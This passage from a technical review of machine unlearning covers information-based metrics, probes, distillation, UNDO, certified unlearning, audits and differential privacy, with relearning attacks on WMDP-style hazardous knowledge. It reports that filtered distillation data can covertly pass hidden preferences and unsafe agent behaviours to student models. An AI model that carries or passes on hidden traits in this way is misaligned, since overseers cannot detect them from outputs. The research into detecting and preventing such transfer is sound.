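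Goel and colleagues' estimator of residual knowledge, like those of Kaneko and Baldwin, provides only a lower limit. A high figure is therefore enough to fail a model, but a figure near zero can't be the "robust certificate of unlearning" that Goel and colleagues suggest it could be.

For image classifiers, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, build the reference model into the measure. They estimate how much each layer's activations reveal about whether a picture belongs to the forget set, add this up over the layers, and compute

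(unlearned − retrained) / (original − retrained).

The result, called the Information Difference Index (IDI), is 0 for a model that matches the retrained one and 1 for a model that still has all the information the original had. A negative value means the model has less information than the retrained one.

To show why outputs aren't enough, Jeon and colleagues built a deliberately superficial method that changes only the last layer of a classifier to stop it from ever predicting the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, this took six seconds. Among six methods, it came closest to the retrained model on a membership test and second closest on the distribution of outputs. Its IDI was exactly 1, because nothing before the last layer had changed.

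They then gave every model a new last layer and trained only that layer on 2% of the data. The retrained model reached at most 41% accuracy on the forgotten class, which shows how much this small amount of training can achieve by itself. Models unlearned with three published methods reached over 82%. Since the new layers were all trained the same way, the difference must come from what the earlier layers had kept.

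In another of their tests, an attack that reads a classifier's activations identified the forgotten pictures with about 95% success in the retrained model, which had never seen them. All the forgotten pictures belonged to one class, so recognizing them required no memory of them. Without the retrained model for comparison, a 95% score could be mistaken for a serious leak.

An IDI near zero is weaker evidence than a high one. It is calculated from estimates that are lower bounds, and the difference between two lower bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound. IDI also adds up the layers, so an excess in one can cancel a shortfall in another. The method SCRUB scored −0.056 on CIFAR-10 but 0.517 on the much larger ImageNet, so a good result on one dataset may not carry over to another.

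### What a failed probe leaves open

A successful probe is strong evidence that the information came from the weights if the prompt doesn't contain the fact, the probe never trained on the fact or on anything that implies it, and the same probe fails on a reference model. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cautions that a probe shows only that information is available, not that the model uses it. This is a serious limitation for an interpretability researcher, but it matters less to a developer worried about attackers, because an attacker who holds the weights can use the probe.

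A failed probe rules out only what that kind of probe could have found at the layers it read, with the data it had. RMU looked safe until someone tested it with a probe that generated answers. PARS trains its model to defeat linear probes at four layers, so a linear probe's low score at one of those layers partly measures how well that training worked.

Even an unlimited probe on every layer could miss the knowledge. Suppose the multiplier network applied m earlier, before the question reaches the stored bits. With m at 0, every activation in the branch would be zero on every prompt, and the other hidden states would match the reference model's. No probe could find the 1,000 bits, because the model would never compute anything from them, but they would still be in the weight file.

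## When does a bound on outputs become a bound on weights?

A developer who can't tell what a set of weights holds can discard it and train a new model on the old model's outputs. This is distillation, which companies already use to turn large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The old model is the teacher and the new one is the student. The teacher's outputs now come before the weights that matter:

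forget set → teacher's weights → teacher's outputs → student's weights.

The student's weights can't carry more information about the forget set than the teacher's outputs did, by the data-processing inequality, so an output-level bound on the teacher becomes a weight-level bound on the student. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) makes the same argument about attacks that try to identify the teacher's training records, which can't be more powerful against the student than against the teacher. The student's bound, like any weight-level bound, still holds after fine-tuning on unrelated text. For example, a student trained from scratch on the multiplier network's outputs with m at 0 doesn't store the 1,000 bits, so an attacker can't switch them back on.

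### What the argument requires

The student must start from random weights independent of the forget set and the teacher. If it starts as a copy of the multiplier network, it already matches the teacher's outputs, so training changes nothing and all 1,000 bits remain in its weights.

The transfer prompts, the texts the teacher responds to, must be free of the removed material. The student's training depends on the prompts as well as the outputs, so a prompt that states the valve setting can carry it from the forget set to the new weights without passing through the teacher's outputs. The developer's choices can also leak removed information. For example, a developer who trains 1,000 students and uses the removed facts to choose one can leak up to 10 bits.

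The bound must also cover everything the teacher passes on. Suppose each token reveals at most a millionth of a bit, given all the earlier ones, and the student trains on a billion tokens. The total can reach 1,000 bits, enough for the whole store. Keeping the total to 1 bit would require a limit of a billionth of a bit per token. A limit that small would have to be proved, because sampling error would be too large to measure it.

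Distillation often gives the student the teacher's full probabilities as well as sampled tokens, and a bound on the sampled tokens doesn't cover the probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives "open" a probability of 50.1% if the removed document said "open" and 49.9% if it said "closed". One sampled token reveals about 3 millionths of a bit about which word the document used, but the exact probability reveals the word completely.

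Full outputs on other questions can also reveal a removed answer. If the secret is the first of a linear model's two weights, a student given their sum and difference can calculate that weight. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) demonstrates this with random data, where no pattern links one example to another. The teacher memorized random labels, and the student trained on its scores for some of the examples. Depending on the amount of data, the student's accuracy on the other examples ranged from near chance to at least 99%.

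The effect also occurs with ordinary pictures. Jagielski and colleagues could tell with 73% accuracy whether a teacher had trained on a certain photograph of a red parrot, using only predictions for ten other pictures. Only two of the ten showed birds, and the other eight had similar red hues.

It is less clear how much of this a student picks up in practice. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that full probabilities can pass on more hidden behavior than sampled text does. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha et al., 2026) reports the reverse for memorized text. The teacher in that study could recite 1,955 passages that a smaller model fine-tuned on the same data could not. A student of the smaller size could recite 18 of them when trained on the teacher's probabilities, and 2.7 times as many when trained on sampled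 text. The two results are compatible, because sampled text can't contain more information than the probabilities behind it but can be easier to learn from. The figure of 18 is hard to interpret, since the student's prompts came from the same data the teacher had memorized.

### A case with a proof

In *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) proved a guarantee of this kind for image classifiers. They split the private data among many teacher models, so each record reaches only one. The teachers vote on the label of a public image, and software adds random noise to the vote counts and reveals only the winning label. One record can change only one teacher's vote, and the noise helps hide that change. A student model then trains on public images, some of which have these labels.

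The leak adds up over the labels, so Papernot and colleagues used only about 100 for handwritten digits and 1,000 for photographs of house numbers. Once the student is trained, further questions to it leak nothing more, and the guarantee holds even against someone who reads its weights. For the digits, the student reached 98% accuracy, and one private record could multiply the probability of any result by at most 7.7, apart from a tiny additive allowance. For the house numbers, accuracy was 91% and the factor was about 3,600, which is too large to rule out much.

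This guarantee protects single records. If a fact appears in documents spread across many teachers, it changes many votes, and the noise no longer hides it. Training a language model also takes far more than 1,000 labels. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes newer methods that apply the same protection to text as a language model generates each token. Anyone can then train on that text without weakening the guarantee, but the guarantee still limits only what individual records contribute.

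### Two students with the same outputs

An experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, shows that the starting weights matter. They trained a small language model, with 100 million weights, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and Korean was the capability to remove. They also trained a reference model, which they call an "oracle", on the English alone.

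Two students were then trained to match the reference model's token probabilities, one starting from the model that knew Korean and the other from random weights. The KL divergence from the reference model fell close to zero for both, so either student would have passed an output test.

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both students and the reference model on about 8 million tokens of Korean. They tried ten learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and compared the attacker's best results at each point in training. The student that had started from the Korean-speaking model recovered the language quickly. The random-start student learned it about as slowly as the reference model, which had never been trained on Korean. A second experiment, which aimed to remove multiplication and division from a model with 300 million weights while keeping addition and subtraction, gave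 the same result.

The two students had the same teacher, prompts and training loss, so the first student's faster relearning must come from its starting weights. This is the most direct evidence that matching a clean model's outputs, even almost perfectly, doesn't remove the capability from the weights.

The data-processing argument doesn't strictly cover the random-start student, because half of its prompts were in Korean. The student still gained no obvious advantage from them, probably because it had to match the reference model's next-token predictions rather than the Korean text itself, and the reference model had no Korean ability.

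A developer normally has no reference model to copy, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Students trained from random weights relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The worst result came from an arithmetic teacher unlearned with RMU, which still got 6.8% of the forbidden problems right and only 62% of the permitted ones. The best arithmetic teacher, unlearned with MaxEnt, scored 1.3% and 80%. MaxEnt pushes the model's predictions on the forget set toward equal probability for every token.

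### Damaging the weights instead of discarding them

Each of these students took as many training steps as the original model. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues propose UNDO, which stands for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It starts with ordinary unlearning, then damages a copy of the unlearned model and trains that copy to match the undamaged one. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × N,

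where N is random noise of the kind used to start a new model. α sets how much of the old model to give up and β sets the size of the noise. If both are 1, the student starts from scratch.

In the language and arithmetic experiments, more damage made the model more resistant to relearning but took more training to repair. At the strongest settings, UNDO produced a model as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. For developers who can't label their whole corpus, that could matter more than the reduction in compute.

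Unless α is 1, however, the student's starting weights depend on the old ones, and the output-level bound does not carry over to them. With β at 0, the damage only shrinks every weight by the same factor, so anyone could reverse it before distillation begins. Even the settings Lee and colleagues used to compare UNDO with other methods, an α of 0.6 and a β of 0.1, reduce the weights to 40% and add fairly little noise. If the noise N has a standard deviation of 1, the signs of the 1,000 stored weights in the multiplier network would remain readable. Distillation may overwrite much of what survives the damage, but no theorem guarantees it, so the evidence for UNDO's resistance is experimental.

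The results on WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge, were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Google's Gemma-2-2B with α = 0.25 and β = 0. The model became more resistant to relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 55% to 49%. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and usefulness. With α = 0.6, the model scored 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

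Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of what Google used to train Gemma-2-2B, while the smaller experiments at an α of 0.6 needed 20–35% of the original amount. If Gemma-2-2B needed the same share, repairing it would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times as many as they used. Their explanation is plausible but untested at scale.

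### Preferences hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, shows that a developer can't meet the conditions just by checking that the teacher's outputs never mention the removed subject. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A teacher instructed to love cats continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards any reply that contains anything else. A student fine-tuned on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instructions, names cats as its favorite animal more often.

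Cloud and colleagues also proved a result for students that start from the same weights as the teacher. The idea is simple if the teacher differs from that starting point by a small change Δ. On an unrelated prompt, let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The teacher's and student's outputs then differ by about g·Δ. A training step of size η moves the student's weights by η(g·Δ)g, and the overlap of this movement with Δ is

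η(g·Δ)²,

which is never negative. Any prompt on which the outputs differ therefore pulls the student toward the teacher's weights, whatever the prompt is about.

A model can acquire a capability this way, as well as a preference. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyzes a digit classifier with extra outputs that have no role in classifying digits. A student with the same starting weights learns to reproduce only those outputs, and only on images of random noise. It can then classify handwritten digits better than chance.

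A shared start also means that the bound must hold for a reader who knows the starting weights. Suppose those weights include the result of a coin toss, and the teacher outputs the true valve setting if the coin landed heads and the opposite setting if it landed tails. Without the starting weights, the output reveals 0 bits about the valve, but the student has those weights and can recover the full bit.

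Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights, which at first suggested that an independent start prevents subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Instructions to love cats shift the teacher's activations in a particular direction, and the student learns a similar shift from the numbers the teacher generates. Different models represent the same trait by different directions, so training on one model's numbers does little to transfer the trait to another.

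Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found transfer between different models, though it is usually weaker. They fine-tuned many students on numbers from a biased teacher, and control students on numbers from an unbiased one. They then counted how many of the biased teacher's students ended up with a stronger preference for the chosen animal than every control student. Pythia and OLMo are two families of small open models.

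| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different start and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these counts were far above chance. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after fine-tuning long enough to harm the students' general language ability, so the effect may be smaller in normal use. When students learned from full probabilities instead of sampled numbers, pairs that shared a starting model had no consistent advantage.

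The preference also doesn't need to be in any meaningful pattern. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often each number came first in the teacher's replies. These draws kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. A filter that looks for references to cats would not flag them.

Subliminal learning can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it largely disappeared when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. It also disappeared when they updated all the weights instead of only a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. But Tang and colleagues found transfer with full updates, so avoiding adapters is not a reliable defense. The effect also extends beyond favorite animals. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe behavior rose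 by 34.3 percentage points in students trained on filtered data.

These results are a bigger problem for certifying unlearning than for doing it in practice. Picking a favorite out of ten animals takes only 3.3 bits, and the student model already has the concept of a cat. The one-page recipe of 24,000 bits would be much harder to pass on by accident, and the randomly initialized students of Lee and colleagues showed no sign of having learned Korean or multiplication. But a certificate has to limit the information in the full outputs, which can't be judged from what the outputs appear to mean.

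### Can robust removal be cheap?

Bruce Lee, the first author of the distillation paper, now suspects that no method can robustly remove a capability from a finished model with little compute. Lee thinks training builds weights that support many behaviors, so removing one capability means rebuilding structure that others share, and the compute required grows with the amount of rebuilding. Removal requires enough damage to the weights, but that damage doesn't guarantee it.

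This seems more convincing for a broad capability such as Korean than for a handful of facts. In the multiplier network, we can remove everything with almost no effort by setting the 1,000 stored weights to zero, but only because we know where they are. Lee makes a similar exception for models that researchers can fully interpret, which don't yet exist at the scale of leading systems.

A method that needs little compute would count against Lee's view if its models relearned held-out facts no faster than a reference model, even under attacks its designers hadn't prepared for. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports progress without distillation, using a method that targets minor components of the hidden states. After relearning, accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP was lower than with other methods, and MMLU scores were about the same or better.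 This is a weaker result than matching a reference model.

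## What does certified unlearning guarantee about the weights?

In certified unlearning, the comparison with a reference model is part of the definition, and it concerns the weights themselves. Consider two random procedures. In one, a developer trains a model on all the data and then unlearns the forget set. In the other, the developer makes a reference model without ever using the forget set. Each procedure gives a distribution of possible weight files. The unlearning is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set S of weight files,

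Pr[unlearned weights in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[reference weights in S] + δ,

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. No kind of weight file can then be much more likely, or much less likely, than it would have been without the forget set. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance, often 10⁻⁵. If both are zero, the two distributions are identical, which *The Unseen Threat* (2026) and others call exact unlearning. The inequality comes from differential privacy, which requires it of training itself whenever one record changes.

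### What follows for an attacker

Choose an attack, such as fine-tuning the model for 75 steps on certain texts and then asking for the valve setting. Let S be the set of weight files on which the attack succeeds. The definition then gives

Pr[success on the unlearned model] ≤ e^ε × Pr[success on the reference model] + δ.

If the attack involves random choices, the inequality holds for each possible outcome of those choices, and therefore on average. It covers any attack that works by processing the weights, including prompting, probing, fine-tuning and methods nobody has invented yet. Researchers call this property immunity to post-processing.

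The exchanged inequality puts a lower bound on the attack's failure rate, and this bound is the tighter of the two when the attack also works often on the reference model. This table shows the tighter bound for δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Success on the reference model | Limit at ε = 0.1 | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 99.97% |
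| 25% | 27.6% | 68% | 99.97% |
| 50% | 54.8% | 82% | 99.98% |

An ε of 8 guarantees nothing useful against an attack that works on the reference model 5% of the time, but it still protects a random password that the reference model would almost never produce. The same limits apply to average test scores. On a test with four options per question, where guessing earns 25%, a certificate with ε = 1 allows an average of 68% after a relearning attack. For a valve setting or a multiple-choice test, a useful ε is closer to 0.1 than to 1.

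The attacker may know anything, including the whole forget set. The data-processing argument for mutual information didn't cover such an attacker, but certified unlearning does, because it compares how the same attacker does against the unlearned model and the reference model. Someone who fine-tunes on the removed text will succeed on both, and there is rightly no guarantee in that case. The certificate also doesn't limit how well the reference model does.

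### Newton steps and the choice of reference

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes an early method for linear models. The training loss is strongly convex, so it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Removing a record moves that point slightly, and one step of Newton's method, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss, moves the weights most of the way to the new lowest point. The direction of the small gradient that remains could still reveal the removed record, so the method hides it by adding a random term to the loss during the original training.

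*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that when the number of weights grows along with the number of records, a single Newton step needs so much noise that it damages the rest of the model, even if only one record is removed. Two steps need far less noise. For similar regularized problems, *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) finds that the number of passes over the retained data grows only logarithmically as ε and δ shrink. Computation is therefore not the main obstacle to certification when the loss is convex.

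Guo and colleagues compared the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch. This comparison is awkward when training involves no randomness, because retraining then always produces the same weights, and an unlearned model with added noise almost never matches them exactly. In 2021 Sekhari and colleagues instead compared the unlearned model with one trained without the forget set and then put through the same unlearning procedure with nothing to delete. Both models get the noise, so their distributions can overlap.

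Most of the newer work uses this reference, which is sensible for removal because the reference still never depends on the forget set. But a bad model can satisfy the definition more easily, since a procedure that replaces any model with pure noise passes perfectly.

### Scrubbing and the price of noise

The "scrubbing" method that Golatkar and colleagues proposed in 2019 bounds the KL divergence between the weight distributions of the unlearned and reference models, instead of using ε and δ. If that divergence is K nats, Pinsker's inequality implies that any attack's probability of success is at most √(K/2) higher on the unlearned model than on the reference model.

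The divergence between two whole distributions of trained networks is hard to calculate, so Golatkar and colleagues compare pairs of training runs that share a random seed, one with the forget set and one without it, and average over seeds. The result is never less than the true divergence. If both runs end with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every weight, this gives the white-box bound again, which simplifies to ½ × (weight distance / σ)².

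Suppose a model has one weight, which training sets to 5.2 with the forget set and to 5.0 without it. Noise with σ = 0.2 leaves 0.5 nats, and an attack could succeed up to 50 percentage points more often. With σ = 2, 0.005 nats remain, and the limit is 5 points. For an (ε, δ) certificate, *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the usual rule:

σ ≥ distance × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

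At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ must be about 4.84 times the distance, which is 0.97 in this example.

For a model with many weights, the rule sets the noise according to the total distance between the two models' weights and adds noise of that size to every weight. The multiplier network has 1,000 stored weights, each +1 or −1, and we assume they are all 0 in the reference model. If each weight got only the noise that would be enough for one weight, σ = 4.84, an attacker could read each sign correctly 58% of the time and learn about 30 bits in total from the 1,000 weights. The total distance is √1,000, or about 32, so the rule requires σ = 153. The attacker then reads each sign correctly only 50.3% of the time.

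That amount of noise is harmless in a branch nobody uses, but it would damage an ordinary network. The developer could add noise only along the line between the model's weights and the retrained weights, but finding that line requires retraining, so they add noise in every direction. Suppose a model with 8 billion weights still works with noise of 0.01 on each. At ε = 1, this noise hides a total distance of about 0.002, or an average difference of roughly 2 hundred-millionths per weight. Two training runs on different data are very unlikely to end that close together.

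The results of Golatkar and colleagues show the difficulty on a small scale. Their full method takes a Newton step and then adds noise, with more noise in directions that matter little for the retained data. For image classifiers, their estimate of the curvature was too crude for the Newton step, so they only added noise. After they scrubbed 100 face pictures, error on test pictures rose from 10.2% to about 14%, and the upper bound on the remaining information was at least 3,000 nats. Telling whether a network trained on each of 100 known pictures takes at most 100 bits, or 69 nats, so a bound of 3,000 nats doesn't rule out identifying all of the pictures it trained on. For a whole class of CIFAR-10 pictures, the bounds were between 370,000 and 460,000 nats.

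The scrubbed networks relearned the removed pictures more slowly than networks treated with methods that mainly changed the outputs. The noise evidently destroyed some information, but the bound was far too loose to show how much.

### Noise in many small doses

Adding all the noise at once tends to ruin a network. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) spread it over a short period of fine-tuning. The developer starts by shrinking the whole list of weights if its length exceeds a limit C₀. At each step, the developer computes a gradient on retained data only, shrinks it if its length exceeds a limit C₁, and updates the weights:

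w ← w − γ × (shrunken gradient + λw) + fresh Gaussian noise.

γ is the step size, and λ sets how strongly each step pulls the weights toward zero. When the steps have supplied enough noise for the target ε and δ, the developer goes on to fine-tune normally on the retain set. This last phase can't weaken the certificate, because it only processes the weights and never uses the forget set.

The proof compares the model with a hypothetical second model that starts from the reference model's weights and goes through the same steps. After the initial shrinking, the two models are at most 2C₀ apart. A gradient step can add at most 2γC₁ to this gap, however irregular the loss is, because neither gradient can be longer than C₁. The pull toward zero narrows the gap, and each addition of noise hides part of what is left. Earlier proofs for neural networks required a smooth loss, and often a known limit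 on how sharply it could curve, but this proof requires neither.

Both networks were tiny. One had about 4,000 weights and classified handwritten digits, and the other had 20,000 and classified CIFAR-10 pictures. Each was made to unlearn a random 10% of its training data at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. In the CIFAR-10 run that Koloskova and colleagues plot, 30 noisy steps cut accuracy to almost zero, and ordinary fine-tuning then restored it. Fine-tuning took 10 passes over the data to reach 40% accuracy, compared with 18 for retraining from scratch, and 23 or 24 passes to reach 50%, compared with 30.

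Another experiment used a larger network, a ResNet-18, but unlearned only a new three-layer section at its end. The earlier layers were trained on public images, so they contained nothing from the forget set and needed no noise. On CIFAR-100, the method reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes, while retraining the new section took 34 to reach the same accuracy. The same shortcut would work for a language model if the developer could show that the original training data didn't include the removed material. It wouldn't help with dangerous knowledge that the model learned during that original training.

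Koloskova and colleagues expect noisy fine-tuning to become harder to use as the number of weights grows. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) shows this happening with ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer with a few million weights. Noisy fine-tuning reduced the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88% to below 20%, and 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning didn't restore it.

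### Can a guarantee for every starting model beat retraining?

Dolgova and Stich also give a more general reason for pessimism. The proof for noisy fine-tuning assumes only that the length of the original model's weight vector is at most C₀, so it covers any two starting points within that limit, including a trained network and an untrained one.

Suppose the whole procedure, with a number of steps fixed in advance, turns a trained network into a good unlearned one 99% of the time. At ε = 1, the same steps applied to an untrained network fail at most about 2.7% of the time. Turning an untrained network into a good one using only the retain set is retraining, so the procedure can't take many fewer steps than the fastest way to retrain.

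This casts doubt on the speedup that Koloskova and colleagues measured. If their certificate is correct and nearly every run reaches 40% accuracy within 10 passes, an untrained network given the same noisy treatment should nearly always do so too. Retraining would then have taken 18 passes because the retraining method was slow, and the original model would have contributed very little to the faster recovery.

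Dolgova and Stich acknowledge that the argument assumes retraining with a slightly higher chance of failure takes about as long as retraining with the original chance, which may be false for some models. It also applies only to methods whose number of steps doesn't depend on the weights they start from. They describe the result as a structural tension, not a strict impossibility. The argument fails at ε = 8, because a 1% chance of failure could become near-certain failure, but a certificate with ε = 8 rules out few attacks anyway.

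A certificate has to hide only the difference between the model trained on all the data and the one trained without the forget set, and these two models may be much closer together than 2C₀. The method therefore replaces 2C₀, which covers every possible starting point, with a distance that the two models exceed only with a small probability ρ. It also divides the weight space into orthogonal blocks and runs the noisy steps in one block at a time while freezing the rest. The noise on each affected weight is as large as before, but with ten blocks each step disturbs only a tenth of the space. The privacy losses of the blocks add up to the total ε.

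Dolgova and Stich tested this on a ResNet-18, a ViT-Tiny and a digit-reading network with 4.36 million weights, with δ = 10⁻⁵ and several values of ε. Accuracy fell less during the noisy steps and recovered better afterwards. When they removed one class from CIFAR-10, the unlearned model scored 83.4% on test images, compared with 86.1% for a retrained model, and took 51 seconds to produce instead of 46 minutes.

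The weak point is the estimate of the distance between the twins. The researchers take a cautiously high value based on ten pairs of training runs that share starting weights and data order. Even if they took the largest of the ten distances, an eleventh pair would have a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it. The certificate should include that chance of failure alongside δ, and it is thousands of times larger than 10⁻⁵. Ten pairs of runs also take much more computation than retraining once, so the method saves time only if the developer can reuse the estimate for many similar deletions. If a later estimate is higher, the developer can recalculate ε for the finished model without repeating the unlearning.

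### Noise fitted to the removed record

Some records hardly affect a model, so removing them should take little noise. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) base a certificate on this in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*. They calculate or bound how far the record to be removed shifts the weights at each training step. They add up these shifts, discounting early ones where later training shrinks their effect, and set the noise in proportion to the total. They then fine-tune the model on the retained data with that much noise to complete the unlearning.

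The method was tested on a linear model with 1,537 weights that estimates depth in photographs of rooms from the features of a large, frozen image network. Training took 800 steps and unlearning took 80. At ε = 1, the median record needed one-eleventh of the noise required by a uniform rule that protects every record equally. The benefit was clearest under a strict guarantee of ε = 0.1, where the typical depth error after unlearning was between 0.8 and 3.0 meters, depending on the record, compared with 4.5 meters under the uniform rule.

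On the same problem, the Newton method of Guo and colleagues gave a certificate with an ε of about 4,000 after 1,000 training steps, because the method assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss. The method of Benarroch and colleagues gave an ε between about 1 and 10 throughout, and the Newton method became competitive with it only after 5,000 steps or more.

The proof covers only this kind of linear model when training is noisy, but without noise it also covers other losses under which two nearby models never drift apart. Nearby models can drift apart in deep networks, and the paper leaves that case open. The approach would probably also help least in safety applications, because a developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability is looking for the records that influenced the model most.

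### Weaker guarantees with similar names

Some "certified" guarantees concern a model's outputs or particular functions of its weights, rather than the distribution of the weights. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) bounds how often an image generator fails to suppress a concept by adding error margins to failure rates measured on samples. With 10,000 independent samples, the sampling margin on one such rate is about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. The bound can be useful for a deployed generator, but it applies only to outputs and doesn't cover fine-tuning. *The Unseen Threat* recommends certifying particular functions of the weights because this is easier for complex models. Such a certificate covers a relearning attack only if the attack is one of those functions.

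Zhang and colleagues address the problem more directly, with what they present as the first guarantee on how deeply a model has forgotten. They add random noise to the weights many times and record how well each noisy copy performs on the removed material. From those scores they calculate a limit on how well noisy copies could perform if someone shifted the weights by up to a fixed distance before the noise was added. For a shift no longer than the noise's standard deviation, at least 90% of the copies must score below the 98.9th percentile of the original scores. The theorem therefore limits the score itself, whereas (ε, δ) only compares the model with a reference model.

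But the bound covers shifted weights with fresh noise added, and an attacker who has found good weights by fine-tuning has no reason to add noise to them. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the bound carries over from one model to a second that certified unlearning has made indistinguishable from the first. The proof guarantees this only with a limited probability, which is at most 37% at ε = 1 and lower if separate training runs tend to end far apart.

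### Checking a certificate

The finished weights can't prove that a developer followed the certified procedure, and Thudi and colleagues show that a complete training log can't either. A dishonest developer can replace each batch in the log that contained a deleted record with another batch that would have changed the weights almost identically. The altered log passes inspection, although the developer has unlearned nothing. They conclude that certified methods also need proof that the developer ran the certified algorithm.

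A verifier would also have to establish that no copy of the random noise added to the weights remains. If the developer added the noise in a single final step and kept a copy, anyone who steals that copy can subtract it from the model and recover the weights as they were before.

Repeated experiments can expose a false certificate. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) train many models and run unlearning on them, choosing at random each time which batches of data the model will learn and then forget. They then guess those batches from the unlearned model's predictions. The better the guesses, the larger ε must be. In their main tests, on a small network that classifies CIFAR-100 pictures, fine-tuning on the retain set and gradient ascent on the forget set both had an ε of at least 79. One method has a proof that holds only for bowl-shaped losses,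 and its ε on this network was at least 142.5. Its certificate was therefore worthless on this network, which inspecting the weight file would not have revealed.

A low audit result is much weaker evidence. Gradient ascent, which has no guarantee, scored only 0.17 on a small model of Shakespeare's text. For the noisy fine-tuning of Koloskova and colleagues, the audit found an ε of about 0 even when the certified value was 100,000. Either the proof greatly overestimates the leak or the audit misses most of it. On two simple convex problems with a certified ε of 100, the audits found at least 2 and at least 11, so both explanations may be partly true. The audits of neural networks also used only the models' predictions, so the multiplier network with m at 0 would pass even though its weights still contain all 1,000 bits.

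### An attacker with the earlier model

The definition assumes that the attacker sees nothing derived from the forget set except the unlearned weights. The certificate therefore doesn't cover someone who downloaded the original model before the developer unlearned it, since they can keep using that copy. Even a partial record of the old model can help an attacker. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite attacks that identify or reconstruct deleted records by comparing a model before and after unlearning, since the difference indicates what the developer removed. Publishing several unlearned versions of one original also weakens the guarantee. If each version gets its own noise, an attacker can average the versions to reduce the noise, and the ε and δ values add up.

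For an open-weight model, a certificate is useful only if the developer unlearns before the first release. For a closed model, it protects against later theft of the new weights, as long as the thief can't also get the old checkpoints and backups.

None of the noise-based certificates described here has covered a language model, and the largest networks they covered had millions of weights, not billions. Other kinds of guarantee may exist at that scale. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) concerns exact deletion in language models with billions of weights, which would require no noise because ε and δ would both be zero. A developer who claims a certificate for a large language model should be able to cite a proof that covers that model's training and report ε, δ and the remaining accuracy.

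## Does removing the influence of data remove the capability?

Certified unlearning borrows its inequality from differential privacy, which Google has used to train a language model with a billion weights. The privacy guarantee covers the weights, so it also holds after fine-tuning on unrelated text. But it limits only how much the model depends on individual pieces of training data, and a capability may not depend on any one piece.

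### Protection for every record in advance

A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of weight files,

Pr[weights trained on D are in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[weights trained on D′ are in S] + δ.

Zhang and colleagues define certified unlearning by applying the same inequality to one chosen forget set after training. Differential privacy applies it to every record before training starts, so nobody has to know in advance which records will cause trouble. If someone later asks the developer to delete one record, the developer can leave the weights unchanged, because their distribution is already close to what it would have been without that record.

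The usual method, DP-SGD, works like the noisy fine-tuning of Koloskova and colleagues, but it runs throughout training and limits the size of each record's gradient separately, so no single record can change the weights much. The noise also interferes with everything else the model learns.

Certified unlearning has an advantage over differential privacy when the forget set is large. A certificate with ε = 1 for 10,000 documents limits their combined influence, while differential privacy with ε = 1 limits the influence of any one of them.

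### How much the weights can hold about one record

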